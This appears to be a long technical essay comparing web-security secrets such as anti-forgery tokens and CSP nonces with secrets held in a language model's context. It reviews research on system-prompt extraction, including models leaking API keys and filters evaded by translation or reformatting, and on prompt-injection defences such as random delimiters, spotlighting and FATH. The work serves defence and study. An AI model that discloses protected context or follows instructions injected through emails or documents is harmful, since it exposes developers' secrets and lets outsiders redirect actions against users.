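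Web servers often compress pages before sending them, storing repeated text only once to save space. Suppose a page contains a secret token and also repeats something from the request, such as a search term. If the search term matches part of the token, the page compresses slightly better. An attacker who can influence the search term and watch the victim's traffic can therefore test guesses at the token by measuring the size of the encrypted replies. Edge (2013) stresses in *Subverting HTTPS with BREACH* that the attack doesn't decrypt anything and only determines whether certain text is on the page.

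The token works only if attackers can't learn it while it is valid, and the attack lets them do so. Like the attack on restarting servers, it lets the attacker confirm one small piece of the secret before moving on to the next, so the token's length gives much less protection than it seems to. A site can meet the conditions for the attack without any obvious mistake. Threatpost quotes the researchers as saying that pages very commonly contain both a token and text from the user.

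Developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, thought their software was less exposed than most because its tokens usually differ from form to form. The possible fixes they listed included turning off compression, separating secrets from user input and changing the secret for every request.

Another repair on the list, masking, changes what the page shows but not the token itself. For each reply, the server picks a fresh random string *r* of the same length as the token *t* and sends *r* together with *t* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. When the form comes back, the server recovers the token as (*t* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *r* = *t*. Both strings change with every reply, so an attacker can't gradually work out the token over many replies.

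### Hostile script on the same site

Changing the token doesn't help if the attacker's code is running on the bank's own page. This can happen through cross-site scripting, where a flaw in a website lets an attacker add JavaScript code to its pages. For example, a discussion forum might display a visitor's comment without making sure that browsers treat it only as text. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, says such code has full access to the victimised site.

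The browser keeps other sites from reading the token, but it treats this script as part of the same site. The script can read the token from the form and send it with its own request, so the token is no longer secret. It could also fill in the visible form and submit it, in which case the browser sends the token automatically and the attacker never needs to know it.

### Script nonces and trusted code

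Content Security Policy, a separate browser defence against injected scripts, lets a site restrict the code that may run on its pages. One version uses a nonce, a random value that the server should generate anew for each page. The server includes the nonce in the policy and on every script it wants to run. The browser refuses scripts without the right nonce, which an attacker who injects a script can't know in advance.

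*Breaking XSS mitigations via Script Gadgets* (Lekies, Kotowicz and Vela Nava, 2017), however, showed how attackers could get approved scripts to run their code, without needing the nonce. Modern websites use libraries of ready-made JavaScript, and some of these look for instructions in the page's markup, the code that describes its structure. A library might take text from a certain attribute and run it as code. The attacker adds markup that contains no script, so the browser treats it as harmless, and the library then runs the text inside it. The researchers call legitimate code that does this a script gadget.

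They tested 16 popular libraries and counted how many allowed a bypass of each defence:

| Defence | Libraries that allowed a bypass |
|---|---|
| Policy that lists approved sources of scripts | 3 of 16 |
| Policy with nonces | 4 of 16 |
| Policy with the "unsafe-eval" option | 10 of 16 |
| Policy with the "strict-dynamic" option | 13 of 16 |

The "unsafe-eval" option lets scripts run text as code, and "strict-dynamic" lets an approved script load further scripts, which then count as approved too. Both make policies easier to use on complicated sites, but they also let approved scripts do more, so attackers have more to gain from misusing those scripts.

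These figures describe libraries, not the share of websites at risk, and an attacker still needs a flaw that lets them add markup to the page. The bypasses work because the nonce shows only that the server approved a script. The browser checks the nonce correctly, but this doesn't limit what the approved script does with text that an attacker wrote. The defense wrongly assumed that an attacker couldn't get the holder of a secret to use it on the attacker's behalf.

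*Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web* (Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the same research, compares its technique to code-reuse attacks on ordinary programs. In both, attackers who can't bring in their own code take control by using pieces of code that are already there. Bittau and colleagues used the ordinary-program version after getting past the canary.

### A random delimiter that works

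Random strings can protect a boundary well when an ordinary program reads them. One example is GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software developers. A job can save named settings, called environment variables, by writing them to a file that the service reads before the next step. A value may run over several lines, so GitHub's toolkit marked its start and end with a delimiter.

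The delimiter was fixed and public. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-35954*, an attacker who could influence one value could include the delimiter in it, end the value early and then set other variables, including the path, which determines where the system looks for programs to run. OSV's *CVE-2022-35954* (2022), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.0 out of 10.

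Version 1.9.1 of the toolkit replaced the fixed delimiter with a random one for each value. An attacker has to write the value before the toolkit picks the delimiter, so they can't steal it in advance and have only one chance to guess it. Unlike a language model reading a boundary marker, the program that reads the file looks for an exact match, so it treats everything before the closing delimiter as part of the value, even text that looks like a command or the end of a section.

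For developers who can't upgrade, NVD suggests making sure that user input doesn't contain the old fixed delimiter, which makes that string a reserved symbol.

The random delimiter protects only the boundary of the value. If a later step in the job runs the value as a command, the attacker can still do damage through its contents.

### From tokens to headers set by the browser

Anti-forgery tokens exist because a server traditionally had no way to determine which site had caused a request. The browser usually has this information and can send it to the server.

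One earlier attempt to use the browser's knowledge relied on SameSite, an attribute that can tell the browser not to attach a cookie to certain requests from other sites. Browser makers tried to apply a moderately strict version of it by default. According to *Cross-Site Request Forgery*, this mostly failed because it broke too many websites, especially those where people log in through another service. Some browsers made an exception for the first two minutes after a site sets a cookie. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* concludes that the defaults don't protect against forgery effectively.

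The newer approach leaves the cookies alone and describes the request. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2020), a draft from the organisation that develops web standards, sets out a group of headers that browsers add to the requests they send. The most useful one here is Sec-Fetch-Site. It has four possible values:

- "same-origin" if the request comes from the same website address, including the same type of connection and port
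- "same-site" if it comes from a related address, such as another subdomain
- "cross-site" if it comes from a different site
- "none" if the user started it directly, for example by typing an address

If the malicious page makes the finance manager's browser ask the bank for a payment, the browser marks the request "cross-site" in the Sec-Fetch-Site header, and the bank can refuse it. The page can't change this label because browsers don't let scripts set headers whose names begin with "Sec-". The header's four possible values are public, so the attacker has no secret to guess or steal. The header doesn't depend on a session, so it also works on login forms and can stop the attack that Barth and colleagues introduced.

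It took some years before servers could rely on it. Mozilla (2021) announced support in version 90 of its Firefox browser, and by 2023 the header was available in all major browsers. In August 2025, the programming language Go added a protection based on it to its standard library, in version 1.25. The documentation in Go's source code describes the decision in a few steps:

1. Allow requests of the types GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are only supposed to retrieve information.
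2. For other requests, use Sec-Fetch-Site to detect and reject those from another origin.
3. If that header is missing, compare the site named in the Origin header with the site that the request is addressed to.
4. If both headers are missing, assume that the request came from the same origin or from a program other than a browser, and allow it.

The final step is defensible because a program that isn't a browser doesn't usually carry a user's cookies from one site to another, so a malicious page can't turn it into the same kind of confused deputy. A forged request could still get through from a very old browser that sends neither header. Willison (2025) put the availability of Sec-Fetch-Site at 94.18% worldwide, with Internet Explorer 11 among the main exceptions. Having followed the problem for 20 years, he welcomed the prospect of giving up hidden form fields.

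Lock's *Automatic CSRF protection based on Fetch Metadata headers* describes a similar protection in a preview of version 11 of .NET, Microsoft's software platform, which had traditionally used tokens. In *Cross-Site Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet*, mkhanas asked OWASP to update its advice, which didn't mention these headers although other OWASP pages already did. OWASP has since added them as a full alternative to tokens. An edit later reduced them to an extra layer of defence, but OWASP reversed that change.

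In *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go*, Edwards cautiously concludes that developers can now do without tokens if they meet certain conditions. One is that a site must not make payments, or any other changes, in response to a GET request, because Go's protection always lets GET requests through in its first step. The headers also can't help once an attacker's script is running on the bank's own page, because the browser will correctly mark that script's requests "same-origin".

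## Whether a model can keep its context secret

A browser protects an anti-forgery token by blocking other sites from reading the page that contains it. A language model has no such barrier between its context and its replies. A developer can tell the model not to repeat an access code, or check what it writes, but the code is still in the context and the model can copy it into a reply.

Research on prompt extraction is the main evidence on how often models reveal their context. Most of these researchers study whether an attacker can steal a developer's whole system prompt, which companies treat as intellectual property. The accounts office only needs to know whether an attacker can get one particular string while it is still valid.

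### How researchers score an extraction

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two scores. An exact match means that every sentence of the true prompt *p* appears in the attacker's guess *g*. An approximate match allows for small differences:

> LCS(*p*, *g*) / |*p*| ≥ 0.9

Here |*p*| is the number of tokens in the prompt. LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other tokens come between them. The attack succeeds if this series covers at least 90% of the prompt.

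Other papers use the same names differently. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) counts a reply as an exact match only if it contains the prompt and nothing else, so a greeting at the start would make it fail. The paper's main score compares meaning by turning both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and counts a similarity of 0.9 or more as a success. Some researchers ask another language model to judge whether the guess preserves the prompt's meaning.

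Word overlap can be a badly misleading measure of how well a guess matches a system prompt. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A guess that tells the agent to refuse to do any of this scores 84 out of 100 for word overlap, while one that correctly describes the task in other words scores 27. One of the embedding-based scores also ranks the wrong guess higher.

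Li and colleagues therefore add two measures of how useful the extracted prompt is. Functionality is how closely a service running on that prompt behaves like the original. Adversarial utility is how much the prompt raises the success rate of a later attack, such as a prompt injection.

The accounts office can't tell from any of these scores whether its access code would leak. Suppose its system prompt is 500 tokens long and the code takes up 10 of them. A reply containing everything except the code recovers 98% of the prompt and counts as a successful extraction, while a reply containing only the code recovers 2% and counts as a failure, even though the employee can now order payments.

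### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Models can invent convincing system prompts that they were never given. In a laboratory, researchers know the true prompt and can compare the model's output with it. When they attack somebody else's product, they usually check whether several attempts agree, because a model is less likely to invent the same text twice.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. When this model was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for all but one of the language models compared. They could also check an extraction from a real product, because a version of Claude 3's system prompt was public. Their extraction lacked three of the public version's sentences and contained one extra. Extractions through several languages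 agreed with each other, so the differences probably arose because the company had changed the prompt in the meantime.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked developers to confirm suspected leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten attempts with the same query produced consistent content and two researchers independently agreed.

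*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents JustAsk, an agent that tries different extraction strategies on a model and learns which ones work. It counts an extraction as successful if the average similarity between attempts, measured with embeddings, is at least 0.7. In tests with a known prompt, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the extracted text's similarity to the actual prompt.

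But a model can also repeat a mistake, so agreement among its answers is good evidence that an answer is stable but weaker evidence that it is true. Of the 41 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever strategy the agent used.

### From Bing Chat to automated attacks

Perez and Ribeiro studied prompt leaking in 2022, using queries they wrote by hand for GPT-3. In February 2023, Ars Technica and The Verge reported on the hidden rules of Microsoft's Bing Chat and its other name, Sydney. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, cite these reports as early evidence that simple queries could recover the prompts of commercial systems.

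Zhang and colleagues then tested prompt extraction on 11 models, using three collections of prompts. Their attack approximately recovered 68% to 95% of the prompts, depending on the model, and cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Prompts leaked even from models, including GPT-4, that marked the system prompt and the user's message separately. The researchers also recovered Bing Chat's rules in Japanese, although those rules told it to refuse. The same request failed in English, probably because a filter blocked replies containing the original wording.

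In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) automated the search for queries that make an application reveal its prompt. They optimised the queries on their own model and prompts, then used them on 50 real applications hosted on Poe, a chatbot platform. The queries recovered the exact prompt of 68% of these applications, compared with 20% for earlier handwritten queries.

### Evidence from 2026

In a much larger survey, Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, with attack queries already circulating in public. The queries extracted the system prompts of 1,064 applications (89%). The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

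Every leaked prompt contained the application's main instructions. About 1.6% of them, which would be around 17 applications, also exposed access secrets such as API keys, which work as passwords for programs. For example, a popular travel planner revealed its key for a mapping service. This is direct evidence that a model can give away a secret string in usable form. The 1.6% figure is not the chance that an application holding such a key will reveal it, because the researchers couldn't count the keys in prompts that stayed hidden, and most applications probably had no key in their prompts.

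About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. The figure shows that they often fail, but not how much they help, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that kept their prompts secret had the same instruction.

Zheng and colleagues reported success on all 41 of their models, and concluded that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". Their own breakdown of what came out is more modest:

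| What JustAsk recovered | Share of models |
|---|---|
| The prompt's actual text | 2% (one model, Grok) |
| Detailed rules and priorities in other words | 29% |
| Basic identity and general principles | 68% |

A model could produce the last kind of answer from its training alone. The researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. Developers using such a service normally write the system prompt themselves, so it is unclear how many of the 41 models had a hidden prompt to extract.

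The cases Zheng and colleagues could check are stronger evidence. The prompt they extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer had published. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, disclosed its own 6,973-token instructions when asked, then helped extract those of its subagents, the specialised agents it directs. The prompt extracted from one subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the text others had recovered from the software itself.

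Prompts seem to be harder to extract when they are long and when users see less of the model's output. In a study from November 2026, Li and colleagues tested an older attack on 150 prompts, ranging from simple roles of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more complex. It also did worse when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only its final answer.

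They then built a stronger attack that reconstructs a prompt section by section. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, it improved on earlier attacks by an average of 12.2% in similarity to the true prompt and 34.3% in functionality. So a complicated product that resists older attacks may still be vulnerable to newer ones.

The system prompt is only part of the context. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before its release. The first 130 of more than 200 attempts failed, and the testers never extracted the system prompt. But when they dictated the format of the assistant's answers instead of asking it about itself, it revealed its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff.

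This matters for the accounts office because its boundary marker sits next to the emails, outside the system prompt, so an instruction to protect "the system prompt" may not cover it. El Yadini argues that the developer has to filter what the application sends to the user, and blames neither the model alone nor LangChain, the framework that connected the assistant's parts. The real system was confidential, so El Yadini demonstrated the leak on a simpler copy, which shows how it happened but not how often it would succeed.

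### Leaks through behaviour and side channels

An attacker can learn about hidden context without getting the model to recite it. System prompts affect ordinary answers, so an innocent question about what an assistant can do may reveal much of its role and limits. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2025) therefore tested their defence against ordinary questions as well as hostile ones. Li and colleagues describe earlier methods that reconstruct a prompt by analysing a service's replies to fixed inputs, or by imitating its style and wording.

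Inference of this kind can expose a hidden rule, such as the one about round sums, because the rule changes what the assistant does. A random string is different. Let *K* be the string, with *b* random bits, and let *R* be everything the attacker sees. If the replies would have been equally likely whatever the string was, then

> P(*K* = *k* | *R*) = P(*K* = *k*) = 2⁻ᵇ

and the attacker is no better off than before. An employee can chat with the assistant all day about its payment policy and learn that a code exists, without learning anything about its characters. Typing in guesses does give information, but each wrong guess rules out only one code.

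A context can also leak through a side channel, which is something other than the content of a reply, such as its timing. Some services cache the work a model has done on the beginning of a context and reuse it when another request starts with the same text, so the reply begins sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can use the timing to learn whether somebody else recently sent a particular text. As with BREACH, the attacker can confirm a guess without seeing the secret. A long random string is still safe unless the system lets the attacker confirm it in small pieces. A provider can close the channel by keeping each customer's cache separate.

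Some services also report the probabilities a model assigned to possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues mention that Morris and others recovered prompts from these probabilities.

A filter that replaces a leaking reply with a blank or a standard refusal can create a side channel, because the attacker learns that the original reply contained something protected. PromptKeeper, a system by Jiang and colleagues, avoids this by generating a new answer from a dummy prompt, so a blocked leak looks like an ordinary reply.

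### Wording and meaning

Models often reveal what their instructions mean without reproducing the text. Jawad and Brunel measured both on the same attacks. The table gives their results for 30 realistic system prompts without any defence, averaged over 59 attack queries:

| Model | At least 90% of the wording recovered | Meaning recovered, according to another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 27% |
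| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 42% |

GPT-5-mini almost never copied its prompt word for word, but it revealed the meaning in about two-fifths of cases, which is enough to expose a hidden rule. These rates are averages over 59 queries, so an attacker who tried all of them on one application would probably do better.

A loose paraphrase of a model's instructions could still contain an exact copy of the access code. The code is a random string with no synonyms, so a model restating its instructions must either copy it exactly or leave it out, and neither column of the table records which it did. The results therefore don't establish that random strings are safe in a model that paraphrases.

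A partial leak can also make a secret easy to guess. A random code of 16 case-sensitive letters and digits has about 95 bits of entropy. If a model reveals the first 15 characters, only about 6 bits remain, and the attacker needs at most 62 guesses. If it reveals only the code's length, the attacker learns almost nothing useful.

### Telling the model not to reveal its prompt

The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to reveal its context, but the evidence on how well this works conflicts. In tests by Das and colleagues, safety instructions cut the success rate of extraction attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to 0% on all three collections of prompts. Without them, the best attack on GPT-4 succeeded up to 99% of the time. With the same defence, attacks on Gemma-2, a smaller open model, still succeeded about 65% to 75% of the time.

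Those zeros are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear, because Das and colleagues wrote the attack queries in advance and did not adapt them to the defence. They also report identical rates for three different attacks in every row of results for this defence, which suggests that the attacks were not measured separately.

Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit with an attacker that adapts. On four newer models with known prompts, a simple instruction reduced the average similarity of the extracted text from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the known types of attack lowered the average to 0.587. It's hard to say how much this protects the prompts, because two unrelated system prompts may also be fairly similar by this measure.

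Whether a model refuses to disclose its context may depend on how the request is worded. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system instructions containing sensitive items such as keys and internal policies. They kept the 46 that all seven of their models protected when asked directly. When they presented the same request as a formatting task, the models disclosed protected content more than 70% of the time for structured formats. They counted paraphrases and fragments as leaks, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models disclosed the keys themselves. They also found that having a reasoning model reword the instructions reduced leaks significantly.

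Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open models. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the result. The researchers compared the average attention on the defensive instruction, *A*(def), with that on the attacker's query, *A*(adv):

> defence attention ratio = *A*(def) / (*A*(def) + *A*(adv))

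The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks, even for the first token of the reply. The two texts started out with nearly equal strength inside the model, and the attacker's query gained only a small advantage in the scores the model calculates for each token. But the model turns those scores into weights with an exponential function, which greatly enlarges small differences. The link between the ratio and successful attacks is a correlation, and attention may not be the whole explanation, but it gave the researchers something to try to change.

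### Defences that change the prompt

Yang and colleagues' own defence, AREA, adds a short series of trained vectors after the defensive instruction. The training raises the attention on that instruction, rewards refusals when a query is hostile and penalises changes to ordinary answers. They compared it with several other defences, using a language model to score both leakage and the quality of normal replies from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

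| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of normal replies (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper, which detects leaks in replies | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with trained vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which moves the prompt into the model's internal vectors | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

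PromptKeeper did much better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but again made normal replies worse. The two defences that remove the text of the prompt leak least, but they lose quality because a limited set of training examples doesn't capture everything a complex prompt does. AREA keeps the text and most of the quality. Training it took about nine minutes per prompt on a powerful graphics processor. AREA also needs access to the model's internals, which a platform operator may have but a developer who uses a model through an API usually does not.

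AREA weakened under the hardest test, in which Yang and colleagues let an attacking model revise its queries up to 90 times and kept those whose results came closest to the true prompt. A real attacker could not make that selection without already knowing the prompt. The similarity in meaning between the output and the prompt rose to about 0.67, but most of the output was paraphrase and general description, not the original text.

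ProxyPrompt, by Zhuang and colleagues (2025), also replaces the original prompt. It searches for substitute vectors that make the model behave the same way but are meaningless to anyone who extracts them. Jawad and Brunel describe the protection as strong, but say that needing access to the model's internals is a serious obstacle for many developers. The method suits the accounts office less well than a company that wants to hide its writing instructions, because the office's model would still have to recognise the correct access code, so the substitute would have to carry information about the code in some form.

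Jawad and Brunel designed PSM for developers without that access. A language model proposes short texts to add to the end of the system prompt. The method tests each proposal against attacks and normal questions, and the model uses the scores to write better ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, the added text cut the recovery of meaning from 59% to 5% on the 59 attack queries, none of which were used in the search. A plain instruction only reduced it to 51%. Answers to normal questions stayed about as close to a set of reference answers as before.

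PSM adds almost no overhead to each reply, but the search takes many queries. A full run of ten rounds, with five proposals per round and 50 attacks on each, uses about 2,500 attack queries for a single system prompt, plus the normal questions. PSM was also not tested against attackers who knew about the added text and adapted to it, or against attacks spread over a conversation.

### Filters and detectors

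An ordinary program can search replies for the prompt before the user sees them. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It cut the success rate of their original attack to 0% on three models, including GPT-4. They then changed the attack to ask the model to alter its output in a way they could reverse. More capable models can follow more of these requests, which gives the attacker more ways to disguise a leak. Despite the filter, the new attack approximately recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from the largest Llama-2 model, but almost none from Alpaca-7B, a small model that was bad at following such requests.

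Translation causes the same problem. In Jawad and Brunel's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a five-word filter reduced the recovery of meaning from 59% to 3% for standard attacks. When the attacks asked for the answer in another language, the filter only reduced it from 59% to 48%. A random string doesn't change when a model translates the text around it, so a filter is more likely to catch an access code than a paragraph of instructions. It can still miss a code that the model has spelled out or encoded.

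Another approach is to monitor the user's queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for patterns across a whole session. It first checks each query by itself, then links queries with similar meanings and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the links look like an extraction attempt. This can catch an attacker who asks for the prompt in small, innocent-looking steps.

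AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of attacks in mixed traffic and wrongly flagged at most about 3.4% of harmless queries. It took an average of 33 milliseconds per query. When it was tested against two attacks that adapt to the replies they receive, at most 1% of prompts leaked exactly, and at most 9% appeared complete somewhere in a reply.

AdvGuard is designed for attackers who type their queries into a session it can monitor. Nayan and colleagues exclude side channels, attackers who work together through several accounts, and instructions that arrive only in documents or tool results. AdvGuard could therefore help against the employee in the accounts office, but they don't claim it would stop instructions in an outsider's email.

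### From leaked prompts to leaked secrets

The studies give developers good reason to assume that a determined user can learn a permanent system prompt. Some context secrets can still be useful because they don't meet the conditions these attacks depend on.

Extracting a secret can take many attempts, so having more time helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used up to 105 queries per prompt, and Quarkslab's team needed 131 attempts to get anything. An access code that stays the same for months gives an employee time to make that many attempts, and the code still works after it leaks.

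If a boundary marker changes with every request, an attacker can't make use of a leaked one unless the request lasts a long time. An agent may read dozens of documents and contact several websites during one task. If it uses the same marker throughout, an attacker could exploit an early leak before the task ends.

The attacker's position matters as much. In all these studies, the attacker could send queries and see at least part of the responses. The outsider who emails the accounts office usually sees no replies, so the 89% leak rate in Yang and colleagues' survey is weak evidence about this attacker. The outsider's chance of learning a secret depends on whether the model will follow instructions in an email and on which actions the application lets the model take. A developer can restrict those actions with ordinary software, even if the model gets no better at keeping secrets.

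The need for an exact copy protects a secret much less. Models can copy short strings accurately, as the leaked API keys show, and an attacker who gets most of a code can guess the rest. A developer can rely on a model to paraphrase a secret only after testing whether it outputs the exact string, which the usual extraction scores do not measure.

The access code does badly on all three points, and the rule about round sums does worse still, because even a paraphrase reveals it. A fresh boundary marker that an outsider never sees is much more likely to stay secret.

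## Random boundary markers around untrusted text

A boundary marker can fail even if it stays secret, because the model has to notice it and act on it. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the application generates a random string such as K7QX29MBTT4R, puts it before and after each email, and tells the model that the text inside is only mail. It discards the string once the model has replied. Twelve random capital letters and digits amount to about 62 bits, so an attacker who fakes the end of the mail section in an email has a negligible chance of guessing the string.

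Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises developers on its platform to mark off untrusted text with a random sequence instead of ordinary symbols such as triple quotation marks, which any attacker can type. It says the sequence should come from a secure source, be too long to guess and change each time the model runs. Developers can also repeat their instructions after the untrusted text, which is called prompt sandwiching. Salesforce says only that the random sequence makes it harder to break out of the enclosure, and gives no figures.

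### Three kinds of spotlighting

Microsoft researchers measured the effect of markers as part of a family of methods they call spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, change the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and explain the change in the system prompt. They describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker at the start and end of the text.
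- Datamarking puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another notation, such as base64, which spells out any data in 64 ordinary characters. Capable models can read it without a separate decoding step.

Delimiting depends most on a secret, because an attacker who knows the delimiter can write it into an email. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting and include it only for comparison.

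Datamarking can use a reserved symbol, like the # sign in the earlier example, chosen from the characters that Unicode sets aside for private use. It can also use a secret mark, a short random string that changes before every call to the model. Five characters drawn from the 32 punctuation marks on a standard keyboard give 32⁵, or about 34 million, possible strings. Hines and colleagues also recommend inserting the marks at random positions, because marks that only replace spaces leave text without spaces unmarked.

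Encoding needs no secret, because the application encodes whatever the sender writes. But the developer has to avoid simple ciphers whose output a sender could control.

To test the three versions, the researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. These are the results when GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents:

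| Defence | Does it need a secret? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | about 50% to 60% |
| Instruction to ignore orders in the document | No | almost as many |
| Delimiting | Yes | about half as many |
| Datamarking | Only if the mark is not a reserved symbol | 3.1% |
| Encoding | No | 0.0% |

The version that relies most on a secret did worst of the three. Encoding did best, but it made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled encoded text well. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier and every attack was a variation on the same simple instruction.

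Hines and colleagues don't claim that spotlighting is secure against a determined attacker. They compare a model's context to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as people's voices. Using separate frequencies stopped voices from triggering the controls by accident, but some callers learned to produce the tones themselves and made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, which common language models don't have.

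### Labels on the answer

Even with a marker around an email, the model must decide what to do with any instructions inside. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives part of this job to an ordinary program. The system asks the model to answer every instruction, including any in outside text, and label each answer. The program then discards the answers that the user didn't ask for.

For each query, the application creates five tags using HMAC, a standard method for computing message authentication codes. Two tags label the user's instruction and the outside text in the model's input, and the other three label the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anything else. The application passes on only the text inside the tag for the answer to the user. If an email in the accounts office tells the assistant to recommend a certain website, the model should put its summary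 of the mail under that tag and the recommendation under the tag for other answers, so that the employee sees only the summary.

On GPT-3.5, five known types of attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, and attacks adapted to the design never succeeded. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, known attacks succeeded up to 10% of the time and adapted ones 26% to 34%, depending on the attacker's goal. In a separate test of 510 simulated tool-use cases, no attack succeeded on either model. The system also made ordinary answers somewhat worse. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated its own answers 6.9 out of 10 on average with the system and 7.9 without it, and Llama 3's answers 6.7 with it and 8.3 without.

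Wang and colleagues assume that attackers may know everything about the defence except the tags, which change with every query. This is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who can only send an email. About three in ten adaptive attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded, although the tags were just as secret there. The program checks the tag exactly, but the model's output determines which answer appears under it. An attacker who influences that output gets a genuine tag on the wrong answer, which makes the model a confused deputy.

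The researchers also tested FATH on GPT-3.5 with parts of the system removed. Without the random tags, adaptive attacks succeeded 6% to 18% of the time. With the tags but without the written policy on how to sort the answers, they succeeded 34% to 56% of the time, so the policy contributed more than the secret tags did. Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive test of FATH since, and both models it was tested on are well out of date.

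### Getting past a marker without forging it

A more basic objection to markers dates from May 2023, when a course made in partnership with OpenAI recommended delimiters to developers to help prevent prompt injection. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) first defeated a fixed delimiter by typing it. He then considered two repairs, stripping delimiters from the user's text or generating random ones. Neither would have stopped his next example, which contained no delimiter. The developer had told the model to summarise a text, but it wrote a poem about a panda instead.

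Willison argues that a delimiter is only more tokens in the one sequence that the model reads, and that an attacker has practically unlimited ways to influence what the model writes next. A single example on a 2023 model can't establish how often this works, but it does show that the defense wrongly assumes nobody can carry out the protected act without the secret. The marker protects the end of the mail section, but the attacker wants a payment. The attacker can get it without ending the mail section if the model follows an instruction that it could correctly identify as part of an email. Attackers got around stack canaries in much the same way, by overwriting data that the canary didn't protect.

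A model may also accept a boundary that isn't an exact copy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that make a model mistake an attacker's text for trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. Data formats separate items with punctuation. An ordinary parser accepts only the exact punctuation, but the models also accepted inexact versions. Across six models, the attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time with JSON, a common data format, and 33% to 100% with data from web pages. Some defences that had cut the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to below 1% let through up to half of these attacks.

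This affects the arithmetic of guessing. If the reader of a *b*-bit marker accepts *m* of the 2ᵇ possible strings as the boundary, an attacker with *g* guesses has this chance of success:

> chance of a successful guess ≤ *g* × *m* / 2ᵇ

When a program requires an exact match, *m* is 1. If a model instead accepts any string that looks roughly right, *m* could be close to 2ᵇ, and then one guess is enough however long the marker is.

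The punctuation that Choi and colleagues studied is public, so their figures don't measure how often a model would accept a wrong random string. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they compared FATH with a simpler defence that only isolates the outside text. Their adaptive attackers made false boundaries from their own random strings and succeeded against the simpler defence 69% to 100% of the time on GPT-3.5. The attacks also used other methods of persuasion, so the false boundaries may not explain all of the successes.

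### Attackers who know about the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, including spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. They objected that developers usually test their defences on fixed sets of known attacks, or with weak automated attacks not tailored to the defence. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they wanted tests to use attackers who know how the defence works and can keep trying.

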